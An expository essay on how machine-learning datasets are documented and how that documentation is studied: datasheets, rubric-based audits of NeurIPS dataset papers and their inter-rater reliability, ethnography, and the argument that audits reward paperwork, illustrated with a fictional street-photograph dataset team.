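# Documentation audits and ethnography as ways of studying how AI datasets are made

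## Dataset curation, its documentation and the ways of studying it

Machine-learning systems learn from datasets, and researchers compare finished systems on further datasets, called benchmarks. The people who build these collections usually describe them in a research paper, on a form with standard questions, or on the web page where others download the files. Auditors read these descriptions and score them. How much the scores reveal about how the data was made is disputed, partly by the auditors themselves. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) scored the documentation of 60 datasets from NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. They wrote that reading documentation cannot replace taking part in the work or talking to the people who did it, that the work may be more complex than anything in the documents or the scoring scheme, and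 that an audit can decline into "box ticking instead of genuine reflection and evaluation". An ethnographic study, in which a researcher spends time among people as they work, would, they said, bring insights that they could not offer.

The answer matters in practice because conferences now require documentation for dataset submissions. In May 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS dataset track, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every submission must include standard fields describing the dataset, such as its limitations, possible biases and intended use.

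### What curation covers

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* that machine-learning researchers often say "curation" when they mean only collection. Information science uses the word for the care of data throughout its life: keeping it intact and authentic, deciding what to include, storing it securely, giving people access, and keeping it usable as technology changes. In this wider sense, dataset curation covers planning, collecting, selecting, cleaning, labelling, releasing and maintaining a dataset. Dataset documentation is everything anyone writes to describe the dataset to others, including the paper, the licence and the notes in the repository.

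The wide sense of curation includes work that is easy to overlook. One standard life cycle for digital data has an "appraise and select" stage, in which curators follow a written policy to decide what to keep and what to discard. Many branches of machine learning have no such stage, because researchers collect as much data as they can and present the dataset's size as a contribution. Much of the skill in data work is also tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down and sometimes couldn't write it down if they tried.

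### The datasheet and its relatives

The datasheet, the best-known form for describing a dataset, comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated as a draft that March. They argued that a bias in a dataset spreads through a machine-learning system much as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies to see where the questions failed. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the stages of the work.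 After feedback from lawyers, they stopped asking outright whether a team had complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They also reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

The 2021 published version of *Datasheets for Datasets* has 57 questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions cover matters such as who paid for the dataset, how the creators drew the sample if it is one, who collected the data and how much they were paid, whether the people in the dataset consented, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it. Creators should read most of the questions before they collect any data and answer them as the work proceeds.

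A datasheet is meant to help people judge whether a dataset suits their task. It is also meant to prompt the dataset's creators to reflect on their work and perhaps change how they do it. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the form, though that would be convenient, because it would undercut this reflection. In a January 2020 draft, they added that the questions were not a checklist and that datasheets were not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". An auditor who takes a full datasheet as a sign of careful curation is therefore assuming more than Gebru and colleagues claimed.

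*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) presented archives as another model, since archivists had long dealt with problems that machine learning was now encountering, such as consent and representation. Jo and Gebru compared the datasheet to the archival appraisal record. At the Hoover Archives in Stanford, where they interviewed staff, committees set the mission and collecting policy. Professional curators then decide whether material is worth collecting, and may still discard individual documents during indexing because they are private or irrelevant. Archivists keep records of these decisions as well as of the holdings. Jo and Gebru urged dataset builders to record what they add and remove in the same way. They called such layers of review and record-keeping "unheard of" in machine-learning data collection.

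In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) called for a separate document for each stage of making a dataset, including an implementation diary where the team records unforeseen circumstances and the reasons for its choices. They reasoned that digital traces are often enough to show what somebody did, so the most important notes are those that explain why.

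Two other forms of documentation have become common. A dataset card is the documentation page that accompanies a dataset on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable metadata format of the same name. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the format, reports that 700,000 datasets use it.

### Ten thousand street photographs

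Suppose a university team sets out to build a dataset of 10,000 labelled street photographs so that others can train software to warn blind pedestrians of blocked pavements. The team is fictional, but its decisions are typical.

The team can state in the datasheet what the dataset is for and that a city council paid for it. The form has no question about abandoned purposes, so they probably won't mention that they first planned to photograph missing kerb ramps but gave up after a week because parked cars hid most of the kerbs.

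Six students collect the data by walking through four cities with their phones. The datasheet has room for the months, the equipment, the pay and the sampling strategy, which is to draw streets at random from a map. Residents shout at the students on some of those streets, and the supervisor tells them over coffee to skip any street where they feel uneasy. They skip about thirty, but the team still considers the sample random and describes it that way.

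The students come back with 14,000 pictures. The team writes in the datasheet, "We removed blurred and duplicate images." One doctoral student judges by eye which pictures are blurred, and she becomes less strict on the last evening, when she is down to 9,600 pictures and the grant application promised 10,000. The team then runs a program that obscures faces and number plates, and names the program in the datasheet. Somebody checks the results by hand for two of the four cities but runs out of time for the other two, and a few months later everyone remembers the check as complete.

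Next, three people label each photograph as clear, partly blocked or blocked, and the majority decides. A datasheet would normally record all of this. After about 3,000 photographs, one labeller asks about café tables in the group chat and is told that a table counts as an obstruction only if a wheelchair could no longer get past, but nobody rechecks the first 3,000.

Small details of how a dataset is made can alter it. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, describe how other researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled images, by following its documented procedure and even taking pictures from the same period. The new dataset had different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from how the builders combined several people's judgements into a single label. Changing how much agreement they required produced a vastly different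 dataset.

For the release, the street team chooses an open licence and a recommended split of the images into training and test sets, and records both. A program drew three random splits, and the team kept the one on which its own baseline model behaved most sensibly. The datasheet also gives an address for corrections, but the student who answers mail there will leave in eight months.

None of this is misconduct, and much of it would bore the reader of a datasheet. A longer form might get the kerb ramps recorded, but documentation rarely covers such alternatives. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, read the repository pages of 100 popular datasets and found that only 2 per cent described other possible ways of sampling, cleaning or labelling. The café tables are harder to record, because nobody on the team thinks of that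 chat message as a decision.

### Four ways of finding out

In a documentation audit, reviewers systematically score a dataset's documentation against a rubric, which lists elements and the criteria for each. They do not watch the work or check the data. Because documentation is easy to gather, a small group can apply the same criteria to dozens or hundreds of datasets and test whether different reviewers give the same marks. For the street photographs, reviewers could establish that the team states a sampling strategy and describes its labelling, but not whether the students visited the streets on the list.

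Data inspection means opening the files and checking the records, labels, sources or licences directly. An inspector can count the photographs, search for faces that the program missed, or relabel a few hundred pictures and compare her labels with the originals. She can then prove a datasheet wrong, which someone who reads only the datasheet can seldom do. If the pictures carry coordinates, she might notice that the thirty streets are missing, but she would not learn why. She also cannot inspect the 4,000 pictures that the team threw away.

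Interviews are good for learning why people made the choices they did. The supervisor can explain about the uneasy streets, and years later the team may still happily talk about kerb ramps. But an interviewer collects recollections, and if she asks about the faces, she will hear that somebody checked them. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and they call inferring behaviour from verbal accounts the "attitudinal fallacy". They were writing about interview and survey research in general, and sociologists still argue over how far the point discredits interviews. The problem is more serious for some questions than for others. The team probably remembers correctly why it dropped the kerb ramps, but an interviewer should not rely on its memory of a tedious afternoon's checking.

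Ethnography, or fieldwork, is the study of people's work through prolonged observation, participation and interviews where the work happens. *An overview of ethnography in healthcare and medical education research* lists several defining features of ethnography, including a natural setting, face-to-face contact, and attention to participants' behaviour as well as their perspectives. Researchers traditionally join a group for months or years, although *Combining ethnography and conversation analysis to explore interaction in dementia care settings* describes a shift in health research towards short or intermittent visits. In a related method, trace ethnography, researchers reconstruct the work from the records it left, such as code histories and forum posts.

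An ethnographer in the street team's office could read the café-table message as it arrived and see that nobody went back to the earlier pictures. She could compare what people say they do with what they actually do, which *Observation and Institutional Ethnography* describes as a strength of observation. The same paper describes institutional ethnography, a branch of the field whose practitioners study how texts organise people's work. They would investigate the datasheet itself, asking who fills it in, when, and whether anybody acts differently as a result.

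She would also miss things. She cannot follow six students through four cities at once, and *The Ethnographic Interview* notes that some information never becomes available at first hand, which is one reason ethnographers also interview people. She could sit beside one team's labellers for months without learning how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or how many other teams settle their labelling rules in a group chat.

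### Complete, accurate and good

Documentation is complete if it contains every item on a given list, and accurate if what it contains is true. The quality that matters to users is the dataset's fitness for a purpose.

Rondina and colleagues measured only completeness. For each item on their list, a reader marked 1 if the information was there, 0 if it was not, and "NA" if the item did not apply. The score is the average of the ones and zeros, so a dataset with 20 out of 30 applicable items in place scores 0.67. If the street team writes that somebody checked all the obscured faces by hand, an auditor with an item for such checks would mark it 1, although the statement is false for two of the four cities. Even if the team documents the dataset completely and accurately, and reports that all the photographs date from dry summer mornings, the dataset is a bad one for pedestrians who go out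 on wet winter nights. A careful team can also build a good dataset and write almost nothing about it.

Whether documentation counts as complete also depends on the questions it is checked against. The street team could answer all 57 questions in the datasheet and still leave out the kerb ramps, the café tables and the two discarded divisions.

Rondina and colleagues defend starting with completeness because any study of other qualities, such as correctness, presupposes it. That seems right, since a claim has to be written down before anyone can check it. But it limits what one can conclude from a completeness score. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that every suggested section was filled in for 86.0 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, against 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. This shows that popular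 datasets tend to have more complete documentation, but not whether that documentation is more accurate or the datasets are better.

The automatic check on this year's NeurIPS submissions has a similar reach. An online tool tests whether a Croissant file is valid, sufficiently complete and loadable by software (NeurIPS, 2026). The recommended hosting platforms generate the core of the file automatically and leave the responsible-AI fields, such as the one for the annotation protocol, to the authors. The street team could complete that field by entering "three labellers, majority vote". Human reviewers see the file, the paper and the photographs, and one of them might ask about café tables.

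## The case for auditing documentation

The papers, datasheets and repository pages that document a dataset are public, so anyone can audit them without permission from the people who made it. An auditor can read about a project that ended years ago as easily as a recent one. After asking the same questions about a few dozen datasets, she also begins to see what nobody writes about, which is hard to notice from inside any one project.

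Bhardwaj and colleagues call their scoring scheme a diagnostic aid. A team can use its own scores to decide what to document next, and the pooled scores of many teams indicate what a whole field neglects. To address tacit knowledge, they include an item on the expertise that the work required, reasoning that people who reuse a dataset can only take account of know-how that somebody has written down.

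They tried out the scheme in two studies, both from 2024. A pilot covered 25 datasets that NeurIPS had published between 2021 and 2023. The main audit, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, reported on 60 datasets, including the pilot's 25 and five more used to test the method further. Its findings about the state of documentation come from the other 30.

### A generous minimum and a demanding ideal

The rubric draws on archival studies, on existing forms such as the datasheet, and on the FAIR principles, a widely used standard under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It had 21 elements when the pilot began, 19 by the pilot's second round and 18 in the main audit. The last element removed was integrity, which concerns whether the data is complete and unaltered. In the pilot's final round, reviewers still disagreed about it on three of the five datasets.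 The table shows the 19-element version, with the criteria for one element from each group.

| Group | Elements | A minimum standard | The matching standard of excellence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose; requirements | Requirements: the creators explain how they framed the problem and planned the dataset | They describe other ways of framing it, and the biases that their own framing brings in |
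| Ethics and reflexivity | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint | Ethicality: they explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, and discuss consent if the data is about people | They go beyond the usual guidelines, for example by describing methods they rejected as harmful |
| Data pipeline | Collection; processing; annotation | Collection: they explain how and why they gathered the data | They give their criteria for choosing sources, and check the sources against them |
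| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; integrity; structured documentation | Representativeness: they define the population and discuss how well the sample represents it | They reflect on how their sampling affects bias |
| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability | Findability: they provide a permanent identifier | They keep data and metadata in a searchable repository |

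The standard of excellence for requirements would at last give the street-photograph team a reason to mention the kerb ramps.

A reviewer first passes or fails each element on the minimum standard. If it passes, she scores it "none", "partial" or "full" on the standard of excellence. Under the rubric's manual, she should pass an element for "any amount or type of discussion" and fail it only if there is no discussion. She should ignore the quality of the answer and whether its technical details are correct, so a team that admits its sample is unrepresentative passes on representativeness.

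The manual by Bhardwaj and colleagues is stricter about missing information. Under the heading "Don't make excuses", it forbids reviewers to fill a gap by inferring what the creators must have been thinking, or to mark an element as not applicable. Rondina and colleagues allowed "NA", for example on questions about people when a dataset contained none. Under the manual, a reviewer who thinks an element doesn't apply should report that as a fault in the rubric.

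One of the manual's sample evaluations covers American Stories, a dataset of text from scanned historical American newspapers. It passed 18 of the 19 elements and failed only on environmental footprint. It passed on collection because its creators describe the process at length, but it got only "partial" on the standard of excellence because the reviewer could not find out why they had chosen the Library of Congress's scans over other sources. It received a pass and a "full" on integrity. The reviewer noted that the creators never discuss integrity directly, but do write in the datasheet that the "material is complete and unaltered". That sentence was enough for the pass, without anyone having to compare the text with the scans.

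### Four reasons why reviewers differed

In the pilot, three reviewers scored every dataset and often disagreed. After the second round, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments with a reference comment for each disputed score and found four recurring difficulties.

Some words, called "false friends", mean different things in different fields. An engineer calls a system reliable if it performs consistently, while an archivist calls a record reliable if it can stand for the facts it attests to. The manual gives the example of a genuine passport that a government issues to a person who doesn't exist, which is authentic but unreliable. The confusion surfaced when three reviewers assessed RefinedWeb, a huge collection of web text for training language models. They had to judge whether its creators explained how the data would stay reliable in later uses. One reviewer gave it "full"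 because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, another gave it "partial" for the maintenance section, and the third gave it "none". The reference answer was "none", because the maintenance plan did not deal with reliability in the archivist's sense.

Open-ended criteria leave room for different expectations, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call interpretative flexibility. For example, three reviewers disagreed about how to score Stanford-ORB, a dataset of 14 real objects for research in three-dimensional graphics, on ethics. To do well at the higher standard, its creators had to go beyond what ethics guidelines ask for. One reviewer saw only a standard statement, another gave some credit for a discussion of possible negative impacts, and a third saw no risk in the dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the three scores as full, partial and none in their text, but as none, partial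 and none in their table.

Reviewers also differed in how thoroughly they checked the datasets. One dataset contained brain measurements in CSV files, a common format for tables. Two reviewers failed it on interoperability because its creators did not explain how the data would work with other tools, while the third gave it top marks at both levels. It passed the minimum standard in the reference comment because CSV is so widely used. But a CSV file is only usable if somebody has defined every column, and a reviewer needs to know the format and spend time with the files to check that properly.

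The last difficulty was scope, or how much a dataset's creators are responsible for documenting. RefinedWeb's creators described curating text for language models as intensive and specialised. One reviewer passed them on domain knowledge, citing skills in web crawling and language processing. The other two failed them for not explaining what skills went into this particular dataset. For a dataset of Chicago police records, reviewers were unsure whether "integrity" referred to the records as collected, their handling, or the final product.

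A better glossary can help with false friends. The other difficulties are harder to remove, and Bhardwaj and colleagues wondered whether reviewers needed to agree. They suggested a version of the rubric that would produce questions and recommendations for the dataset creators instead of scores. This would probably lead to better conversations, but it would sacrifice comparisons between datasets, which are one of the main reasons to audit. In the main audit, they kept the scores and tried to improve agreement between reviewers.

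### How to read an agreement of 0.90

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different reviewers give the same documentation the same scores. Both studies measured it with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. For a single dataset, the ICC compares two kinds of variation: how much the average score differs from one element to the next, and how much the reviewers differ over the same element. If the first is large and the second small, the scores mostly reflect the documentation. The version in the pilot, called "average-measures, consistency", is:

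ICC = (MS between − MS error) / MS between

MS stands for mean square, a sum of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences in it. Suppose two reviewers score four elements, with "none" as 0, "partial" as 1 and "full" as 2.

| Element | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Processing | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ethicality | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
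| Findability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of all eight scores is 1. The four element averages differ from it by 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2.5. Multiplying by the number of reviewers, 2, gives 5, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of elements) gives a mean square between elements of 1.67.

Both reviewers have the same overall average, so neither is stricter, and the rest of the variation is error. On processing and on ethicality, each reviewer's score is 0.5 from the pair's average. The four squared differences of 0.25 add up to 1, and dividing by 3 again gives a mean square error of 0.33. The ICC is (1.67 − 0.33) / 1.67, or 0.80.

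Bhardwaj and colleagues follow a convention that rates values of 0.75 and above as "excellent", 0.60 to 0.74 as "good", 0.40 to 0.59 as "fair", and lower values as "poor". The imaginary reviewers therefore achieve excellent agreement, although they gave the same score on only two of the four elements. One reason is that an average-measures ICC describes the reliability of the reviewers' average, which is steadier than either reviewer's score alone. For a single reviewer, the figure would be (1.67 − 0.33) / (1.67 + 0.33), or 0.67. A research team that publishes averages can fairly report the higher number, but a conference that assigned one reviewer per dataset should expect the lower one.

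The formula measures "consistency", so it ignores a constant difference in strictness between reviewers. If reviewer A had given scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1, and reviewer B had given 1, 1, 0 and 0, they would never have agreed, but the formula would give a perfect 1 because B was always one point stricter. This doesn't seriously affect the main audit. In its last round, four reviewers shared the 30 datasets and two of them scored each one, so Bhardwaj and colleagues switched to a one-way ICC, which counts differences in strictness as error. Reviewers A and B would get only 0.25 on that measure.

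Reviewers agreed much more as the work went on. In the pilot, the ICC for individual datasets ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and all five datasets in the last round had an ICC of 0.76 or higher. Reviewers disagreed on 32 per cent of scores in the training round, then on 25, 23 and 7 per cent in later rounds. In the last round of the main audit, the median ICC across the 30 datasets was 0.90.

The reason agreement rose is less clear. The team improved the rubric and the manual after each round, but the reviewers were also getting more practice, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Discussion between reviewers may also have raised agreement. From the third round of the pilot onwards, the reviewers held a "disagreement review", in which they read one another's evaluations, debated the differences and could change their scores. Disagreement fell from 23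 to 7 per cent in that third round. In describing the final round, Bhardwaj and colleagues present the disagreement review as part of the scoring, before the calculation, which implies that the 0.90 was calculated from scores that reviewers had already had a chance to reconcile. If so, two people who scored the same datasets without speaking to each other would probably agree less.

The disagreement review made sense because documentation is often scattered over a paper, its appendix, a website and a code repository, and a second reader can point out a passage that the first one missed. But a reviewer who changed her mind about an element for one dataset did not necessarily rescore it for the others, so scores may have become less consistent across datasets even as reviewers agreed more about each one. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this effect was small.

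Even perfect agreement would be agreement about a text. Two careful reviewers would both pass the street-photograph team on representativeness, skipped streets and all.

### What the main audit found

The quality of documentation varied widely across the 30 datasets. Averaged across two reviewers, the best-documented dataset passed 86 per cent of the 18 elements and the worst passed 39 per cent. On the standard of excellence, the best dataset scored "full" on half of the elements, and two datasets received no "full" scores.

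All of the datasets passed the criteria for purpose, suitability and reliability, and 93 per cent passed those for collection, processing and annotation. None passed those for context awareness or environmental footprint. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that researchers document what is closest to building models, which is also what they have to report to get published.

That is plausible, but some elements are also easier to pass than others. Almost any research paper explains its purpose in the introduction. On reliability, teams tended to pass by describing what the data represents, such as the videos behind a set of screen captures, but to fall short of the higher standard because nobody else could obtain the videos to check. A pass rate of 100 per cent on reliability therefore doesn't mean that the data is reliable. Environmental footprint is harder to pass because the criterion requires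 a quantitative assessment rather than a general discussion.

The criterion for context awareness seems to have become stricter after the pilot. In the final round, papers failed it if they had no dedicated positionality statement, a passage in which authors say how their background and viewpoint shaped the work. American Stories had passed in the pilot without one because it warns that the newspapers reflect the biases of their editors and columnists. Reviewers can apply a narrow criterion more uniformly, and in the second round of the pilot they had disagreed about context awareness on four datasets out of five. But the narrow criterion also makes the final round's zero less informative. The zero shows that machine-learning researchers don't write positionality statements, but not how much they think about where their data comes from.

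The scores for the standard of excellence are harder to dismiss. Of the 18 elements, 14 had a pass rate above 50 per cent at the minimum standard, but only one earned "full" in more than half of the evaluations at the standard of excellence. Fewer than 20 per cent of papers got even a "partial" on ethics. Most of the teams that discussed consent, or weighed benefits against harms, did only what the usual checklists required.

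The audit also compared datasets by year. The median dataset from 2021 passed 78 per cent of the elements, against 67 per cent for 2022 and 61 per cent for 2023. The median share of "full" scores fell from 29 to 25 to 13 per cent, and the use of structured documentation such as datasheets fell from 80 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2023. With only ten datasets from each year, that last drop amounts to about three datasets and could easily be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of improvement, although NeurIPS had added requirements in the meantime, and the reason cannot be determined from the scores alone.

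### When the form contradicts the paper

During the pilot, Bhardwaj and colleagues took a closer look at the "context documents" for the 25 datasets, meaning datasheets, checklists and similar forms. Six datasets had none. One of the six teams had promised documentation on a website, but the reviewers couldn't find it there.

Other teams had altered the form. One, with a dataset of low-light photographs, replaced the standard questions about suitable and unsuitable uses with a single heading and described only the suitable uses. Another, with a dataset about emotional responses to video, supplied a sheet on existential risks from future AI systems, which had nothing on how the team had collected the data. Some answers were too short to be useful. One team answered "GitHub" to the question of whether its set of programming puzzles would be updated.

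Some answers also contradicted the rest of the documentation. Two teams indicated in a checklist that their papers discussed the negative social impacts of their work, but the reviewers found no such discussion. One of these teams also marked the questions about new datasets as "not applicable", although it was releasing a new dataset.

An auditor can catch such errors without opening a data file, by comparing one document with another. This strength of the method goes beyond measuring completeness, but it depends on close reading. At the minimum standard, the rubric's element on structured documentation requires only a recognised kind of form, so "GitHub" would not stop a team from passing. Close reading also revealed honesty that a simple score would miss. The brain-measurement dataset's creators said openly that they had no permanent identifier and were looking into how to get one.

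### Other audits, other yardsticks

Auditors can assess different fields with the same questions, so they can tell whether one field's documentation is poor compared with that of related fields. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 NeurIPS dataset papers published from 2021 to 2023 with papers in data journals, which specialise in describing scientific datasets. The NeurIPS papers did better on every measure.

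| Topic that the papers cover | Data journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Speech context (language datasets) | 17.21% | 72.22% |
| Infrastructure | 73.66% | 95.59% |

These papers come from the same conference and years as the ones that all failed on context awareness. The two results are compatible, since a paper can raise social concerns without containing a positionality statement. But readers who saw only one result would form very different impressions of NeurIPS depending on which one they saw, so an audit score needs to be reported with its criteria.

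Audits with different rubrics have found some of the same gaps. Rondina and colleagues found that hardly any popular datasets came with a description of the alternatives their creators had considered, which fits the low scores on the standard of excellence. Yang's count of Hugging Face dataset cards covered thousands of datasets, too many to read at an hour each, but it recorded only which sections the creators had filled in.

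Auditors can also read documentation without scoring it. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) examined 114 papers on computer-vision datasets to see what their authors valued. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who required their reviewers to read the study, summarize it as finding that the field valued model-building over data work, efficiency over careful curation, and a stance of neutrality over disclosing the researchers' own viewpoint. This kind of reading is harder to repeat than a checklist, but it offers an explanation for why so many papers omit the same items.

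At the other extreme, software can do the counting. NeurIPS (2025) reviewed its 2025 dataset track using the machine-readable Croissant files that authors submitted. At first, 11.9 per cent of the files lacked a licence, 4.9 per cent lacked a description and 3.5 per cent lacked a web address for the data. NeurIPS also reported that few authors used the fields for collection practices, biases and sensitive content, which were still optional.

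*Croissant Baker* (2026) later checked all 497 accepted papers from 2025 and could retrieve a Croissant file for 426 of them, or 85.7 per cent. Only three of the 72 papers with no public address for a dataset had a file, compared with all but two of the other 425. Among papers with a dataset to download, compliance with this requirement, which software can check, had become nearly universal.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) extends the argument for audits by proposing rubrics with automated measures of quality. It acknowledges the progress at NeurIPS but objects that conference policies still mainly call for descriptive metadata. On this view, existing audits measure too little and need better rubrics.

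### A reviewer for documentation

Bhardwaj and colleagues want conferences to build audits into peer review. NeurIPS already asked reviewers whether a dataset's documentation was detailed enough, but only in a single broad question. Reviewers often disagree about papers in general. At the 2014 conference, the organisers had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results implied that a different committee would have accepted only about half of the same papers. A repeat of the experiment in 2021 gave a consistent result.

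They therefore propose a separate "dataset documentation" reviewer, who would score submissions with the rubric. At first, this reviewer would see only flagged papers, as ethics reviewers do, and might later join the regular review team. The scores would count towards acceptance, on the grounds that other researchers cannot properly reuse a poorly documented dataset. Authors would have the rubric in advance and could use it while building the dataset.

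The time required seems manageable. An evaluation took between 35 minutes and two hours, and about an hour on average in the later rounds. NeurIPS reports that its dataset track received 1,995 submissions in 2025 and had 2,680 reviewers. If two people each spent an hour on every submission, the total would be just under 4,000 hours, or about an hour and a half per reviewer.

Reviewers would also need training. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that reviewers needed practice and some knowledge of data curation to use the rubric, and they worried about expecting machine-learning experts to acquire that knowledge. This is one reason they prefer a specialist reviewer. But a specialist would still be scoring the text, and authors who had the rubric in advance could raise their scores by adding a few sentences without changing the data.

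## The case that audits reward paperwork

Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement without the reflection or change of practice it is meant to prompt. Social scientists were writing about it long before anyone scored a datasheet, usually in studies of schools, hospitals and British universities. They worried that audits lead honest people to put their effort where the auditor will see it. Few of them accused people of lying on forms.

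### Where the argument comes from

In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some procedures because outsiders expect them, even though nobody can show that they are useful. A school with certified teachers, a curriculum and a timetable looks like a proper school, so it gets pupils and public money. But general rules seldom fit what a particular class needs, so schools keep the official structure to satisfy inspectors and parents while teachers teach as they think best, with little scrutiny. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for this gap between an organisation's formal account of its work and the work itself.

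Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test how common decoupling is. They also thought decoupling could protect the work, because teachers can keep using their judgement while the paperwork satisfies outsiders. If they are right, neither good nor poor paperwork reliably shows how careful a team is.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, applied a similar suspicion to auditing. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power 1999, first published in 1997), he traced the spread of audits to political demands for accountability and control. Outsiders can check an organisation only after someone has made it auditable by turning its performance into records. For example, an inspector who cannot judge a lecture on medieval law can still confirm that the department has a procedure for reviewing lectures. Power doubted that such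 checks give the assurance people expect, and he argued that audits also impose their own values on the organisations they examine. The paperwork may remain separate from the organisation's actual work or take it over. Power gave the example of his colleague Paul Preston, who was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading documents from a national assessment of research instead of doing his own research.

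Maltby observed in *There is no such thing as audit society* that Power's terms had spread through the social sciences and into serious journalism. The evidence for them is narrower than their use. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) addresses three criticisms of Power's book: it centred on Britain, it tended to pick cases because they already showed the effect, and it had no theory of what keeps the effect going. The second criticism matters most here, because studying only organisations that show the effect cannot establish how common it is.

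In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized the idea in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, in the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She used degree results as an example. The more an upper second-class degree becomes what everyone expects, the less it distinguishes one student from another. In 2000 she edited *Audit Cultures*, a collection in which anthropologists described how audit changes the way people in universities and other institutions work and think about themselves. Much of this evidence comes from people inside the institutions. It describes what being audited is like but gives little indication of how large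 the effect is.

### How effort moves to the form

Applied to datasets, the argument runs in five steps.

1. Somebody wants a quality that is hard to see. A conference wants carefully curated datasets, but its reviewers cannot watch the curation.
2. They choose a visible proxy, the documentation. At first this may work well, since a team that took care over its data probably has more to write about it.
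3. They attach a reward to the proxy, such as acceptance at the conference.
4. Authors move their effort to the proxy. For the street-photograph team, an afternoon on the form would raise the score, while a week spent relabelling the first 3,000 pictures would not.
5. The proxy stops tracking the quality. Careless teams catch up on paper, and a high score mostly shows that somebody read the rubric.

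Audits reward paperwork most where nobody compares the form with the work it describes. If a reviewer might ask two of the labellers about café tables, a vague answer on the form becomes embarrassing.

High stakes also encourage paperwork, particularly near a cut-off. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, cite research from several fields in which measurements became less reliable the more people used them for decisions, especially close to a threshold. If a conference required 12 of the rubric's 18 elements, a team with 11 would have more reason to write another paragraph than a team with 17.

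Lack of time matters because the form tends to come last, in the week of the deadline, when it is too late to collect anything again. The person who fills it in may not have done the work. In the street team, the doctoral student who sorted the blurred pictures might leave the form to a co-author. He would copy her sentence about removing blurred pictures from the draft paper into the form, without knowing that she had become less strict on the last evening.

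### From 61 to 78 per cent

Suppose that two days before the conference deadline, the street team's finished dataset passes 11 of the 18 elements at the minimum standard, or 61 per cent. It fails the other seven, including context awareness, environmental footprint and requirements.

For context awareness, the team adds the required positionality statement. Its four sentences give the members' countries and disciplines and mention that none of the members is blind. For environmental footprint, a team member looks up the power consumption of a laptop and a server, multiplies it by the hours of use, and notes that the estimate leaves out travel.

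For requirements, the team writes a creation plan that explains how the problem of blocked pavements became a task of sorting photographs into three categories, and how the team decided to draw streets at random from a map. The kerb ramps do not appear, because by now the plan describes what happened. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that teams often write the plan after making the data, and that such accounts tend to record conclusions without the reasons for them. But a reviewer who has only the finished text can't easily tell when the team wrote it.

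The dataset now passes 14 elements, or 78 per cent. No photograph or label has changed, and nobody has checked the obscured faces in the other two cities.

These two percentages are also the median pass rates that the main audit found for datasets from 2023 and 2021. Adding three paragraphs would therefore raise a typical 2023 dataset to the 2021 level. All 30 datasets in that audit failed on context awareness and environmental footprint, so every team could have gained 11 percentage points by writing the two paragraphs on those topics, without working on the data itself.

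The new text has some value, though how much depends on the element it addresses. Users learn something relevant, for example, when they read that nobody on the team is blind.

| Elements | What new text can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose; structured documentation; findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability | Gives users something they can act on, such as a licence, a permanent identifier or instructions for access | The identifier leads nowhere, or the team had no right to grant the licence |
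| Requirements; domain knowledge; collection; processing; annotation; environmental footprint | Tells users about work that is already over | The account is wrong, or omits what mattered |
| Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability | Tells users how far they can trust the data | Nobody made the checks that the text implies |
| Ethicality; context awareness | Reports that people consented, or that the team reflected | The people never agreed, or the team copied the paragraph |

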